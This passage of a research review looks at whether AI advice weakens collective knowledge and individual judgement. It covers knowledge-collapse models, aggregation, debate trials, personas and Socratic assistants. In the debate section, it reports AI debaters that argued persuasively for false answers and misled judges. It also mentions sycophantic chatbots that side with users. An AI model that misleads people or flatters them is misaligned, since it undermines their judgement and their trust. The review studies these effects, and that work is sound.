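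Below that line, a society that loses all its general knowledge can't recover it. A society that starts with plenty can still avoid this outcome if AI advice isn't too accurate. As the advice improves, the society needs to start with more knowledge, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting amount is enough. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "complete collapse". The old books still exist, but they no longer help people understand a world that has changed.

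A k of 1.25 means that when the reward for extra effort falls by 1%, people cut their effort by about 4%. Most estimates for paid work are much lower, with a 1% change in pay changing working hours by less than 1%, though people may give up studying more readily than paid work. Complete collapse therefore seems much less likely than a partial decline, which the model predicts whether k is above or below 1.25.

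### Should governments limit the accuracy of AI advice?

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random noise to AI advice to make it less accurate. For the case with a trap, the best policy they find has two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people go back to learning and rebuild the shared stock of knowledge, and then allows advice up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run payoff. The MIT Stone Center summary says a two-phase policy is necessary in general, but the original paper says the first phase is unnecessary if the stock is already large enough.

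They judge policies by the average payoff over an endless future, so losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't count, even though people could get worse diagnoses in those years. The regulator would also need to know the best accuracy, which depends on the same unmeasured parameters. A cap set too low would make advice worse for no benefit.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, that accuracy has too many dimensions to regulate easily, and that countries would have to agree. They think limits within particular professions are more realistic. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins compares the proposal to "garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

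Helping people pool what they learn is a better option, because in the model a larger pool (I) always raises long-run payoffs and makes collapse less likely. But the returns diminish quickly. With k at 1.2 and an already very large pool, a society would need a pool about 12 times larger to tolerate one more unit of AI precision.

Pooling is also automatic in the model, but real people need a reason to check and publish what they know. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets reward personalised prediction and neglect checking and public reasoning. He wants public and community institutions that reward verification. This addresses the cause more directly than making the advice less precise, because it rewards people for the part of learning that benefits others.

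### Would experienced people keep knowledge alive?

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real people can use what they learn for decades, which gives them more reason to learn. Some also teach, edit or advise for a living, or because they care about the people who come after them.

Robbins bases her objection on these people. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who argue that human longevity evolved partly because grandmothers helped to provide for the young. Someone like this shares what she knows for reasons other than solving her own problem, so she has no reason to stop when AI solves it for her. Adding even a few such people to the model gives shared knowledge a steady inflow, so it can no longer settle at zero.

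She is right that shared knowledge would not fall to zero, but the loss could still be large. Suppose that, in the earlier example, experienced people supply a tenth of what everyone together supplied before AI, and everyone else stops learning. Shared knowledge then settles at about 0.09, roughly a third of its level without AI. And if trainees learn less because they have AI, as the programmers learning Trio did, there may be fewer experienced people to supply that knowledge in thirty years.

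### What if AI makes discoveries of its own?

In the basic model, AI gives personal advice but adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to all biologists. The assumption became harder to defend in 2026, when AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

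Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension, which adds a term Z for what AI discovers:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + aIe + Z) + S

Shared knowledge then cannot stay at zero here either. In the earlier example, with advice of precision 1, it returns to its level without AI if Z is about 0.047, a little over half of what people used to contribute. If AI discovers more than that, the society ends up knowing more than it did before AI.

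They show that more accurate advice still reduces shared knowledge for any given Z. But Z and T probably change together, because better models tend to both give better advice and make more discoveries. In another extension, more accurate AI also helps people pool their knowledge. The decline continues unless pooling improves fast enough. When k is 2, each extra unit of AI precision would eventually have to make the pool at least 1.65 times larger to prevent the decline.

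How much AI discovers probably varies a lot by subject. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce real novelty where a machine can check the result, as with formal proofs. The same methods can't establish whether a new eye drop makes older drivers drowsy, because somebody has to use the drops and report what happens. AI might still help by making the report easier to write, a point Kallel and El Louadi make about doctors who write up difficult cases for publication. In the equations, this help would raise *a*, the shared knowledge that each unit of effort produces.

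### Would people start learning again?

The downward spiral depends on people having less reason to learn when general knowledge is poor. It is also plausible that they would have more reason to learn, since someone who can't get a reliable answer may try to work it out themselves.

Alan Rogers modelled this possibility in 1988. In his model, individuals either make the effort to learn what is true now or copy somebody else without that effort. Copying spreads until so much copied knowledge is out of date that learning is equally worthwhile. Knowledge then stops declining, but the population is no better off than one in which nobody copies. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies this to AI. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it uses up 0.2 of that, asking the AI, which takes no effort, is the better choice only while the AI is right more than 80%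 of the time. Below that, some people go back to finding answers themselves. Le concludes that someone must always keep making the effort to learn.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model. Model collapse is when AI models deteriorate because they were trained on AI output. The paper distinguishes tasks by how strong this effect is and how much reason people have to do the work themselves. Where the effect is strong and people have good reason to work, some keep contributing while others rely on AI. Where they have little reason, some use AI and the rest contribute nothing.

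Which kind of feedback is stronger probably depends on the subject. If a bus timetable is wrong, people can go to the stop and look, but in a field where nobody remembers the basics, they may not know how to start finding the right answer themselves. Rogers's correction also requires users to notice that the answers have become worse, but in the experiments with misleading chatbots, many people accepted wrong answers.

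The quality of AI advice may not stay constant either. Acemoglu and colleagues' equations hold this quality, T, fixed even if general knowledge vanishes. Le tested what happens when models learn from other models, using simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each generation learned from the previous one's output, mixed with varying amounts of Darwin's own text. After twelve generations with none of Darwin's text mixed in, only 20% of the rare words in the original training text were left. The figure was 49% when Darwin's text made up 10% of the mix, and 86% when it made up half.

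Keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss entirely, which is reassuring for companies that store their old data. But old data can't contain new facts. When Le trained a larger model on 2,000 invented facts that changed over time, the model gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. All of these models were far smaller than commercial ones, whose developers can also choose and check their data.

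### Are people contributing less already?

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of those sites were in countries with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general loss of interest in such sites is unlikely to explain the fall. Experienced users cut back about as much as others did, which counts against the idea that experienced people will keep contributing regardless of AI.

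Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liang Lyu and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar. Lyu's team found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

These findings support the first step of the argument, that people share less in public when AI can solve their private problem. They don't show that general knowledge has declined. The site may have already answered some of the missing questions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats. If AI companies train on those chats, the knowledge can still reach other users through the models, but outsiders can no longer read or correct it. The Stack Overflow estimate comes from the first months of a chatbot much weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to the effect's current size.

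Nobody has observed the rest of the spiral, in which a smaller shared stock of knowledge gives the next generation less reason to learn. Kallel and El Louadi propose testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. But that prediction comes from their simplified version of the model. The original model holds T fixed, so it wouldn't be refuted if the advice stayed good.

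### What if the AI learns from the people it advises?

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave effort aside and ask how well a society combines what its members already know. In their model, each person starts with one independent, imperfect estimate of the same number, such as the crash risk of drivers aged 79. The best group estimate is the plain average. As in the jury theorem, the group is valuable because its members' errors are independent.

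People then repeatedly adjust their estimates towards those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The final consensus usually differs from the plain average, because some people have too much influence. The researchers then add an AI aggregator, which learns from people's beliefs and influences them in turn:

A(next) = ρA + (1 − ρ) × Σ wᵢpᵢ

pᵢ(next) = (1 − bᵢ) × Σ Wᵢⱼpⱼ + bᵢA

A is the AI's output, pᵢ is person i's estimate, and Σ sums over everyone. The training weight wᵢ is person i's share of the AI's training data, Wᵢⱼ is how much person i listens to person j, and bᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The share of its old output that the AI keeps at each update is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, so a low ρ means fast retraining. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of the starting estimates, and the AI helps if it makes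 this gap smaller.

The main result concerns two groups whose members mostly listen to their own group. A designer rarely knows exactly how separate the groups are or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of possibilities. Such weights exist if the AI retrains slowly enough. If it retrains faster than a certain threshold, no range of weights always helps.

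An example shows why. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and people are 50 times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group. The AI's training data represents everyone equally, and people who use the AI give it half the weight in their estimates. The majority should have 67% of the influence on the consensus. The equations give it:

| Who uses the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.5) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.999) |
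|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| Both groups | 67% | 67% |
| Only the minority | 96% | 69% |
| Only the majority | 28% | 66% |

If only the minority uses the AI, its members absorb the majority's views from it, while the majority still hears little from them. If only the majority uses it, the reverse happens. With fast retraining, no single weighting of the training data does better than no AI in both cases, because the majority's share would have to be below 11% in the first and above 89% in the second.

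Slow retraining helps because it keeps the AI's output close to people's original estimates, which they formed independently. But this only helps if nobody learns anything new after the start. In a changing world, a system that replaced only a thousandth of its output at each update would soon be out of date. The proof also covers only ranges that include very separate groups, although the researchers say this condition may not be necessary. If a designer knows the network and who relies on the AI, some training weights will reduce the gap even with fast retraining.

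### Is one global system worse than several local ones?

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global aggregator with local ones, such as a regional newspaper, a professional body or an AI system trained on one field. They prove that replacing the local aggregators with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The proof relies on these conditions:

- There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them.
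- On the other topic, people start with an estimate of 0, although the informed group's average is 1.
- Each local aggregator trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.
- The global aggregator handles the topics separately, but with the same training weights and the same pattern of reliance for both.

The learning gaps below are for the two groups from the previous example, with fast retraining. Each informed group gives its local aggregator half the weight, and the other group gives it a quarter.

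| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| One global aggregator | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

(The last sum differs slightly because of rounding.)

The proof needs only the sum of the two gaps. Under a global aggregator, the sum is always exactly 1, because any influence that one group gains on both topics, the other group loses. Under local aggregators, the sum is always less than 1, so replacing them with a global one must widen at least one gap. The theorem doesn't imply that a global aggregator is worse than none. The gaps also add up to 1 without an aggregator, so adding a global one can improve one topic only by making the other worse by the same amount.

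The local aggregators do better largely because each relies on the groups that understand its topic. The global one gives a group the same weight on every topic, even one the group knows nothing about, and counts that ignorance as an estimate of 0. Real AI systems don't have to work like this. A single model that relied on eye specialists for questions about sight and on the licensing authority for the rules would be closer to a set of local aggregators, even if one company ran it. The theorem is therefore a good argument against weighting people's beliefs the same way on every topic, but a weaker one against a single model or provider. Six competing chatbots that all used the same weights on every topic would have the same problem.

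## Would several sources, voices or systems protect judgement better than one?

A society gains from having several systems only if they contribute something different. An individual user might gain in another way, by comparing several answers. Few experiments vary only the number of sources, voices or systems, but some come close.

### Do people learn more from links than from a summary?

In 2025 Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published seven experiments with 10,462 people, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, researched the topic with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend advice.

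Google and ChatGPT might have given people different facts, so in the next experiment 1,979 people got the same information, either as linked websites or as one summary. Another experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries. Across the experiments, people who learned from a summary spent less time on it, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter advice that was more like everyone else's. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

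The difference appeared even when the facts were the same, so it probably comes from who combined the sources, not from how many there were. Adding live web links to the summary didn't remove the difference either, which counts against the idea that a chatbot only needs to cite more sources. But the experiments relied on what people said they had learned and on the advice they wrote, without testing their knowledge, and participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a simple practical question, such as when to plant beans, may also be glad to save the time.

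In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research cars with either a conventional search engine or an AI one. The AI users were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but they relied too much on the AI when it was wrong.

Chatbots may also lead people towards information that fits their existing views. Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) that people asked more one-sided questions of a conversational AI system than of a search engine, and that an AI that expressed the user's own opinion increased this bias. One possible reason is that a full sentence has more room for an opinion than a few keywords do. For example, someone might ask a chatbot "Isn't it cruel to take an old man's car away?" but type "driving over 75 rules" into a search engine, which invites a different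 answer.

A page of links provides several sources only to people who open them, and about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to another website, according to *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes findings consistent with individual AI users exploring more, so chatbots don't necessarily narrow what people read. People can also combine chatbots with search. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students using AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then checking and revising the answer with a search engine, so they still do at least some of the comparison themselves.

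### The case for several voices

Ghosh and colleagues would change the chatbot itself. Their mock-up shows four personas (a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher) answering side by side. If the woman asked about her father's driving, the Optimist might suggest a refresher course. The Skeptic might ask whether general crash figures apply to a man who drives only to the shops, and she would have to weigh the responses herself.

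Ghosh and colleagues attribute three harms to the single finished answer. Users hand over their thinking to the chatbot, its political slant narrows their opinions, and the answer leaves out the values and knowledge of people poorly represented in the training data. They call this single voice the "enabling condition" that lets all three harms reach the user, though they don't claim it is the only cause. They argue that "a common origin implies a common fix".

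Harms that reach users by the same route can still need different remedies. Several voices could help with the first harm by giving the user something to compare. They would help less with a political slant that all the personas share. The third harm is even harder to remedy, and some of the evidence in the review counts against the proposed solution. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had four models answer survey questions as particular Egyptians and Americans would. The models' answers kept a Western slant however the researchers worded the request, and were worst when the models played women, younger people, and people with less education or lower social class. A persona can therefore appear to give a group's views when its answers are only an unreliable imitation of them.

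Much of the inspiration for the design comes from multiplayer games. In *Space Station 13*, for example, players take roles such as captain or engineer, and no one knows the whole station, so they have good reason to listen to one another. By contrast, personas on one model may share its memory, so the Philosopher may have no information that the Optimist lacks. Players also combine what they know as a group, whereas the user of this design has to combine the personas' answers alone.

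The review tested no interface, and its authors say it is unknown whether users would gradually learn to ignore a voice that always objects.

### Can extra voices simply add pressure?

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) varied the number of AI agents while keeping their arguments the same. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. A single agent made all the arguments, while groups of three or five took turns making them. The agents all took the same stance, which matched the participant's opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other.

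When agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved opinions about half a point towards the agents' side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them slightly the other way. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. The number of agents made no clear difference on one of the two topics, or to how far opinions moved when the agents already agreed with participants. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating.

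The agents in this experiment didn't have "distinct stances", although Ghosh and colleagues cite it as evidence that such agents can broaden what users encounter. The experiment is better evidence for a danger they also mention, that a group of similar voices can push people into agreeing. Participants who met several agents reported more social pressure, even though the extra agents gave them no extra information. A company could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive by having it speak through three friendly characters.

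### What happens when two AI systems argue?

Opposing voices may work differently. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

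*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an early trial with both human and AI debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them doubted the mainstream science on the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life. The table gives the share of judgements that were correct.

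| Trial | With a single adviser | With a two-sided debate |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 74% afterwards | 84% afterwards |
| The same trial, AI debaters | 80% afterwards | 78% afterwards |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% before, 60% after | 63% before, 70% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% before, 49% after | 41% before, 58% after |

In the two newer trials, debate helped and the single adviser didn't. The gain in the last row looks large partly because those judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the subject. When the judges were asked about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. They may have learned which side won without understanding the subject much better.

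In each of these two trials, both debaters were copies of the same model. A second voice can therefore be useful even if it has no knowledge that the first lacks, just by pointing out flaws in the first one's argument. But two copies of a model can't correct an error they share, and if neither of the two answers on offer is right, nothing in the debate prompts either copy to mention the right one.

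These results don't show that a debate is better than one honest answer. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, people ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for the falsehood. (Both figures follow from the paper's counts.) If an adviser argued for the truth with probability q, and people responded to it in the same way, they would be right with probability:

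0.37 + 0.47q

When q is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people achieved with debate. If the adviser is right more often than that, people would do better hearing only the adviser. Choosing between a debate and a single answer therefore involves much the same trade-off as deciding whether to defer.

A second voice may help more when a model can argue well for something false. In the 2023 trial, judges were right more often when the AI adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy. GPT-4o, which Rahman and colleagues used, misled people much more successfully, though the tasks were also different. Carro and colleagues note that earlier trials had mixed results too. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't reliably beat letting judges answer directly.

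None of these trials included a single voice that set out the best case for each side, which any current chatbot will do on request. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether people benefit from hearing two voices or from hearing two sets of arguments. If the benefit comes from the arguments, the woman can get most of it by asking one chatbot for the best case on each side.

### Does showing both sides mislead people about settled facts?

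Giving a false claim equal time may make it look more respectable than it is. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate led participants with mainstream views to abandon about 13% of the answers they had got right and correct about 43% of those they had got wrong. As a rough estimate, debate at those rates would improve accuracy only on questions that fewer than about 76% of people would otherwise get right. If 90% of people already knew the answer, debate would reduce that to about 82%.

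This probably overstates the harm. The same group changed about 9% of their right answers even when a single adviser agreed with those answers, so some people seem to change their minds whatever they hear. People may also be less likely to change their minds about settled questions, such as whether the Earth is round, than about the claims in this trial, which the researchers chose because they were difficult. Still, a chatbot that staged a debate about every question would do some harm, so it should probably do this only for questions on which informed people disagree. Someone would have to decide which questions those are, and a provider that decided for a billion users would have considerable power over what they regarded as open to doubt.

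The trials also concern claims with a known answer. Nobody can score the woman's decision about how much her father's freedom is worth, so it is unclear how far the results apply to weighing reasons. False balance is also less of a danger in her decision, since no expert can settle it for her.

### Would people use several voices?

Several answers take longer to read than one. Song and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people felt overwhelmed or confused when agents told them different things. Ghosh and colleagues note that games in which a player controls a group usually have only three to five active voices. They also describe a layout with one main voice and dissent available on demand. That would suit people who usually want a quick answer, but they would have to suspect that a question was controversial before asking for the dissent.

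The best evidence on whether people would put up with the extra work is fairly encouraging. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four priorities for AI safety. Each person tried three methods, on different topics, and later rated their satisfaction out of 10:

- joining a discussion with four AI agents who played other members of the public (7.6);
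- being interviewed by an AI agent, which then represented them in such a discussion (6.9);
- being interviewed by a single AI system, which wrote the budget alone (6.1).

People therefore preferred the method that took the most effort, although some found it hard to keep up with the agents. Those who liked the single system tended to call it "clear" and "easy". But participants were paid and had set aside the time. The discussion also gave them a more direct say, which they may have valued more than the variety of voices. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction and fairness, but didn't test whether people reasoned better.

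In simulations, they also found that an agent had more influence on the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A panel of voices can therefore look balanced while one dominates. Characters may also fail to stay distinct. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted back towards their model's own views during a debate.

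Users who choose the voices may pick ones that agree with them. Ghosh and colleagues worry about people "inviting only friction they find comfortable", and the sycophancy experiments support this concern, since people preferred and trusted the chatbot that took their side. The woman might keep the persona who thinks her father is being unreasonable and mute the one who asks how he will see his friends. If the company picks the voices, it can steer her through its selection. A possible compromise is to let users add voices but not remove the one that disagrees with them most. No trial described here tested this arrangement, and users could still scroll past that voice.

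### Three ways to make a model pluralistic

A panel of personas can only draw on the views its model can express. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to widen that range by training or designing models to reflect varied human values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of such alignment in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.) If asked about the father, it might explain why some families would take the keys, others would insist on an assessment, and others would leave the choice to him. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, such as that of someone who believes children owe their parents obedience. A distributional model gives each answer as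 often as people in some population would give it. If 60% of that population would tell him to stop driving, 60% of the model's responses would too.

These forms protect different things. The Overton form shows each user the disagreement, but everyone sees the same version of it, and the developer decides which views count as reasonable. The distributional form can preserve a variety of opinions across society, but each person still gets one finished answer and leaves the weighing to the machine. It would also be a very bad way to answer factual questions, because if a tenth of the population believed a dangerous myth about a medicine, the model would tell that myth to a tenth of users. Steerable models give users the most control, but users can use it to hear only what they like.

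In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed a system in which a large general model consults a pool of smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular political or cultural community. The general model can summarise their responses, select the most relevant one, or combine their probabilities for each answer. This is closer to having several sources than one model adopting several personas, because the community models have learned from different material. A community could in principle correct its own model without waiting for a large company. But the general model still writes the summary, so it could understate their disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues add that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated measures or expert ratings, so little is known about how people would use them.

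### Should AI development itself be more varied?

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to leading AI companies' goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people at most tasks. They argue that this goal concentrates money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers, and that intelligence belongs largely to groups of people who communicate and remember things together. They compare centralised AI with Soviet planning, in which officials couldn't see enough local detail to run an economy and ended up pursuing crude targets.

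Their alternative is a variety of approaches that share three commitments. Technology should complement what people already do well (complementarity), help them decide together what it is for (participation), and develop in many communities that learn from one another (mutualism). Their examples are Wikipedia, Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, and the work of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to augment human intellect and whose team demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968.

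The paper appeared a year before ChatGPT, and its claim that the dominant approach is unproductive has held up poorly, since general-purpose models now help a great many people with their work. Even in 2021, the authors cited AlphaFold as an example of technology that complements people, though it came from DeepMind, a company they criticise for centralisation. A concentrated industry can evidently make tools that leave people with more to do. But the worry about control doesn't depend on the technology failing, and it may be more pressing now that the technology works.

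The argument is also about who directs research, so it supports the claim about judgement only indirectly. More developers would give users more independent answers only if their models differed, and models from different companies already tend to give similar answers. The result on local aggregators depends on whose knowledge a system uses rather than on how many companies there are.

### Who decides what the question is?

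A system that gives varied answers can still leave one party in control of the question. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces or represents varied answers, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected can challenge the categories, the evidence and the way the system combines their opinions.

One of Mushkani's examples is a project to make an image generator produce more inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and many answered that neither was better. That might have meant that the images were equally good, or that a picture can't show whether a place feels welcoming. But the training method turned their judgements into a simple preference for one image or the other,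 so it could make little use of the distinction. People still preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, so consulting them did improve the results. Mushkani presents the case as an illustration, not a test, of his theory.

The same thing can happen in a chatbot. Four personas might argue about whether the woman's father is safe to drive, and their disagreement might be real enough to satisfy any measure of varied output. Yet none of them may ask whether the buses are the reason he can't get to his card game without a car. Koralus's test of a stable judgement doesn't check for missing questions either. The woman's brother, or the father himself, might notice the omission sooner than a fifth persona would.

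Mushkani would give affected people rights to revise categories, appeal decisions and sometimes stop a system's release. He accepts that someone has to exclude views that would deny other people equal standing, and he wants the reasons to be public and open to appeal. He also accepts that participation takes time and that communities grow tired of consultation, particularly when nobody pays them. These rights make most sense for a city that uses AI to plan its streets. A chatbot with a billion users has no obvious community to consult, and most of its users will never read the rules that shape its answers.

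## Can a single assistant help people reach their own judgement?

A provider can keep one model and one voice and still change when, or whether, the assistant gives an answer. The assistant might ask questions, wait to answer until the user has committed to a view, or lay out the evidence and leave the conclusion to her. These designs don't add another source, so they are relevant mainly to the claim that AI help weakens judgement.

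### An assistant that asks questions

Suppose the woman asks a Socratic assistant whether her father should stop driving. It asks why she is worried now, and she mentions a scrape in a supermarket car park. It asks whether she would worry about a forty-year-old who had done the same. She wouldn't, and she realises that she was really frightened by a junction at dusk. She decides to ask him to stop driving at night. The ordinary chatbot suggested much the same thing in its first reply, but now she can explain why she chose it and what would change her mind.

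Koralus means roughly this when he compares the assistant to a philosophy tutor, whose own views guide her questions but may never become clear to a beginner.

Koralus calls the set of questions that a community thinks worth asking about a subject an "inquiry complex". For older drivers, it might include an optician's questions about seeing at dusk and other families' questions about lifts to the shops. The assistant would use these sets to help the user reach a judgement that survives questioning, with as little effort as possible. Koralus doesn't value effort for its own sake, unlike many other designers, who want AI to make people work harder. The assistant could meet his condition by asking only questions whose answers could change the decision. Asking the woman how her father would get home from his card game might change what she does, while asking her to define "safe" could take hours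 without affecting her decision.

His list of required features goes well beyond questioning:

- Communities supply the sets of questions, and users choose which communities to draw on.
- Conversations are private enough to protect freedom of thought, because people who expect an audience may censor themselves even while deliberating.
- Outsiders can't tamper with the system.
- Users own their assistants, so no company or government can change the questions or cut off the service without their consent.
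- Assistants learn from users and from one another, with the users' permission.
- Users can shop for assistants and question sets in a market, and replace parts as the technology improves.

Privacy and ownership would limit a dominant provider's power even if Socratic questioning turned out to be useless. The market is riskier because Koralus wants assistants to compete partly on how well they suit the user's personality, and people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. The winner might therefore be the assistant that asks the fewest uncomfortable questions. Letting people choose their communities has a similar weakness, since someone who trusts only a forum of like-minded people will get that forum's questions. Koralus describes the system only in outline and reports no trial of it.

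### Do the questions improve people's reasoning?

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that helps pupils with argumentative essays. In an invented example from the paper, a pupil has written that getting the right answer from AI means we have learned. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows that, and the pupil concedes that it might only show copying. MAIKE asks what would be better evidence of learning, and the pupil suggests being able to explain the answer and solve a similar problem without AI. MAIKE then asks how the essay should change, and the pupil rewrites the sentence.

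In the trial, Favero and colleagues randomly assigned 65 real pupils at four Swiss secondary schools to use either MAIKE or a plainer chatbot that ran on the same language model. Both chatbots had instructions not to write any of the essay, but only MAIKE diagnosed weaknesses in a pupil's argument and chose questions to match. Three pupils barely took part, which left 62 for the main analysis.

| | MAIKE | Plainer chatbot |
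|---|---|---|
| Messages about the ideas in the essay | 56% | 44% |
| Pupils whose overall essay score rose | 12 of 30 | 13 of 32 |
| Pupils whose overall essay score fell | 0 of 30 | 3 of 32 |
| Pupils whose logic score rose | 5 of 30 | 11 of 32 |

MAIKE's users talked more about ideas than the other chatbot's users did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the several outcomes tested. Their essays didn't improve more often. The scoring was too coarse to detect a small benefit, because each quality had only three grades and the two teachers marking the essays often disagreed. MAIKE also typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with four for the other chatbot, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

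Talking about ideas had almost no correlation with improvement. However, MAIKE users who more often followed a message about ideas with a real change to the essay tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 in the other group). This is only a hint for designers, because the researchers checked thirteen patterns and keener pupils may do more of everything. Neither group could get finished answers, and nobody took a later test without AI, so the trial can't show whether questioning is better than giving answers, or whether any benefit lasts.

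Questions did worse than direct answers in *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), where 98 adults judged whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, they could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, direct advice would be that he co-founded Nike, while the Socratic advice was the question "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Direct answers and step-by-step explanations clearly raised accuracy. Socratic questions didn't, and they took about 18 seconds longer per claim than direct answers, but people still became more confident after them.

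The comparison favours direct answers, because the researchers built them from the evidence that settled each claim, so they were always right. Each style was also tested on a different set of five claims, which may explain some of the differences. But the result does show a limit to asking questions, since someone who doesn't know how Nike and ASICS are connected can't find out by being asked.

Favero and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues with the opposite result. People were better at spotting flawed logic when the AI phrased its feedback as a question than when it explained the flaw. The two results are compatible because people can find a gap in an argument by examining it, but they can't find a missing fact that way. The woman needs someone to tell her the legal eyesight standard, but a question may be more useful when she is deciding how much her father's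 evenings matter.

Badly aimed questions can also annoy people. *Critical Inker* (2026) reports a pilot of a writing assistant with seven people, four of whom got Socratic questions. One of the four complained about a question that the essay answered in its next few sentences, but also said that arguing with the AI had helped to flesh out the point. Developers can catch some of these faults by testing with simulated students, which are language models playing the part. Such tests can show whether a tutor gives the answer away, but not whether real students learn anything.

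### Answering before the AI does

In another design, the assistant gives its answer only after the user has given hers. A user who reads the assistant's answer first might never find out what she thinks. The woman types a provisional view, that he should stop because of what happened at the junction, and then sees what the assistant would advise. If they disagree, she has two sets of reasons to compare.

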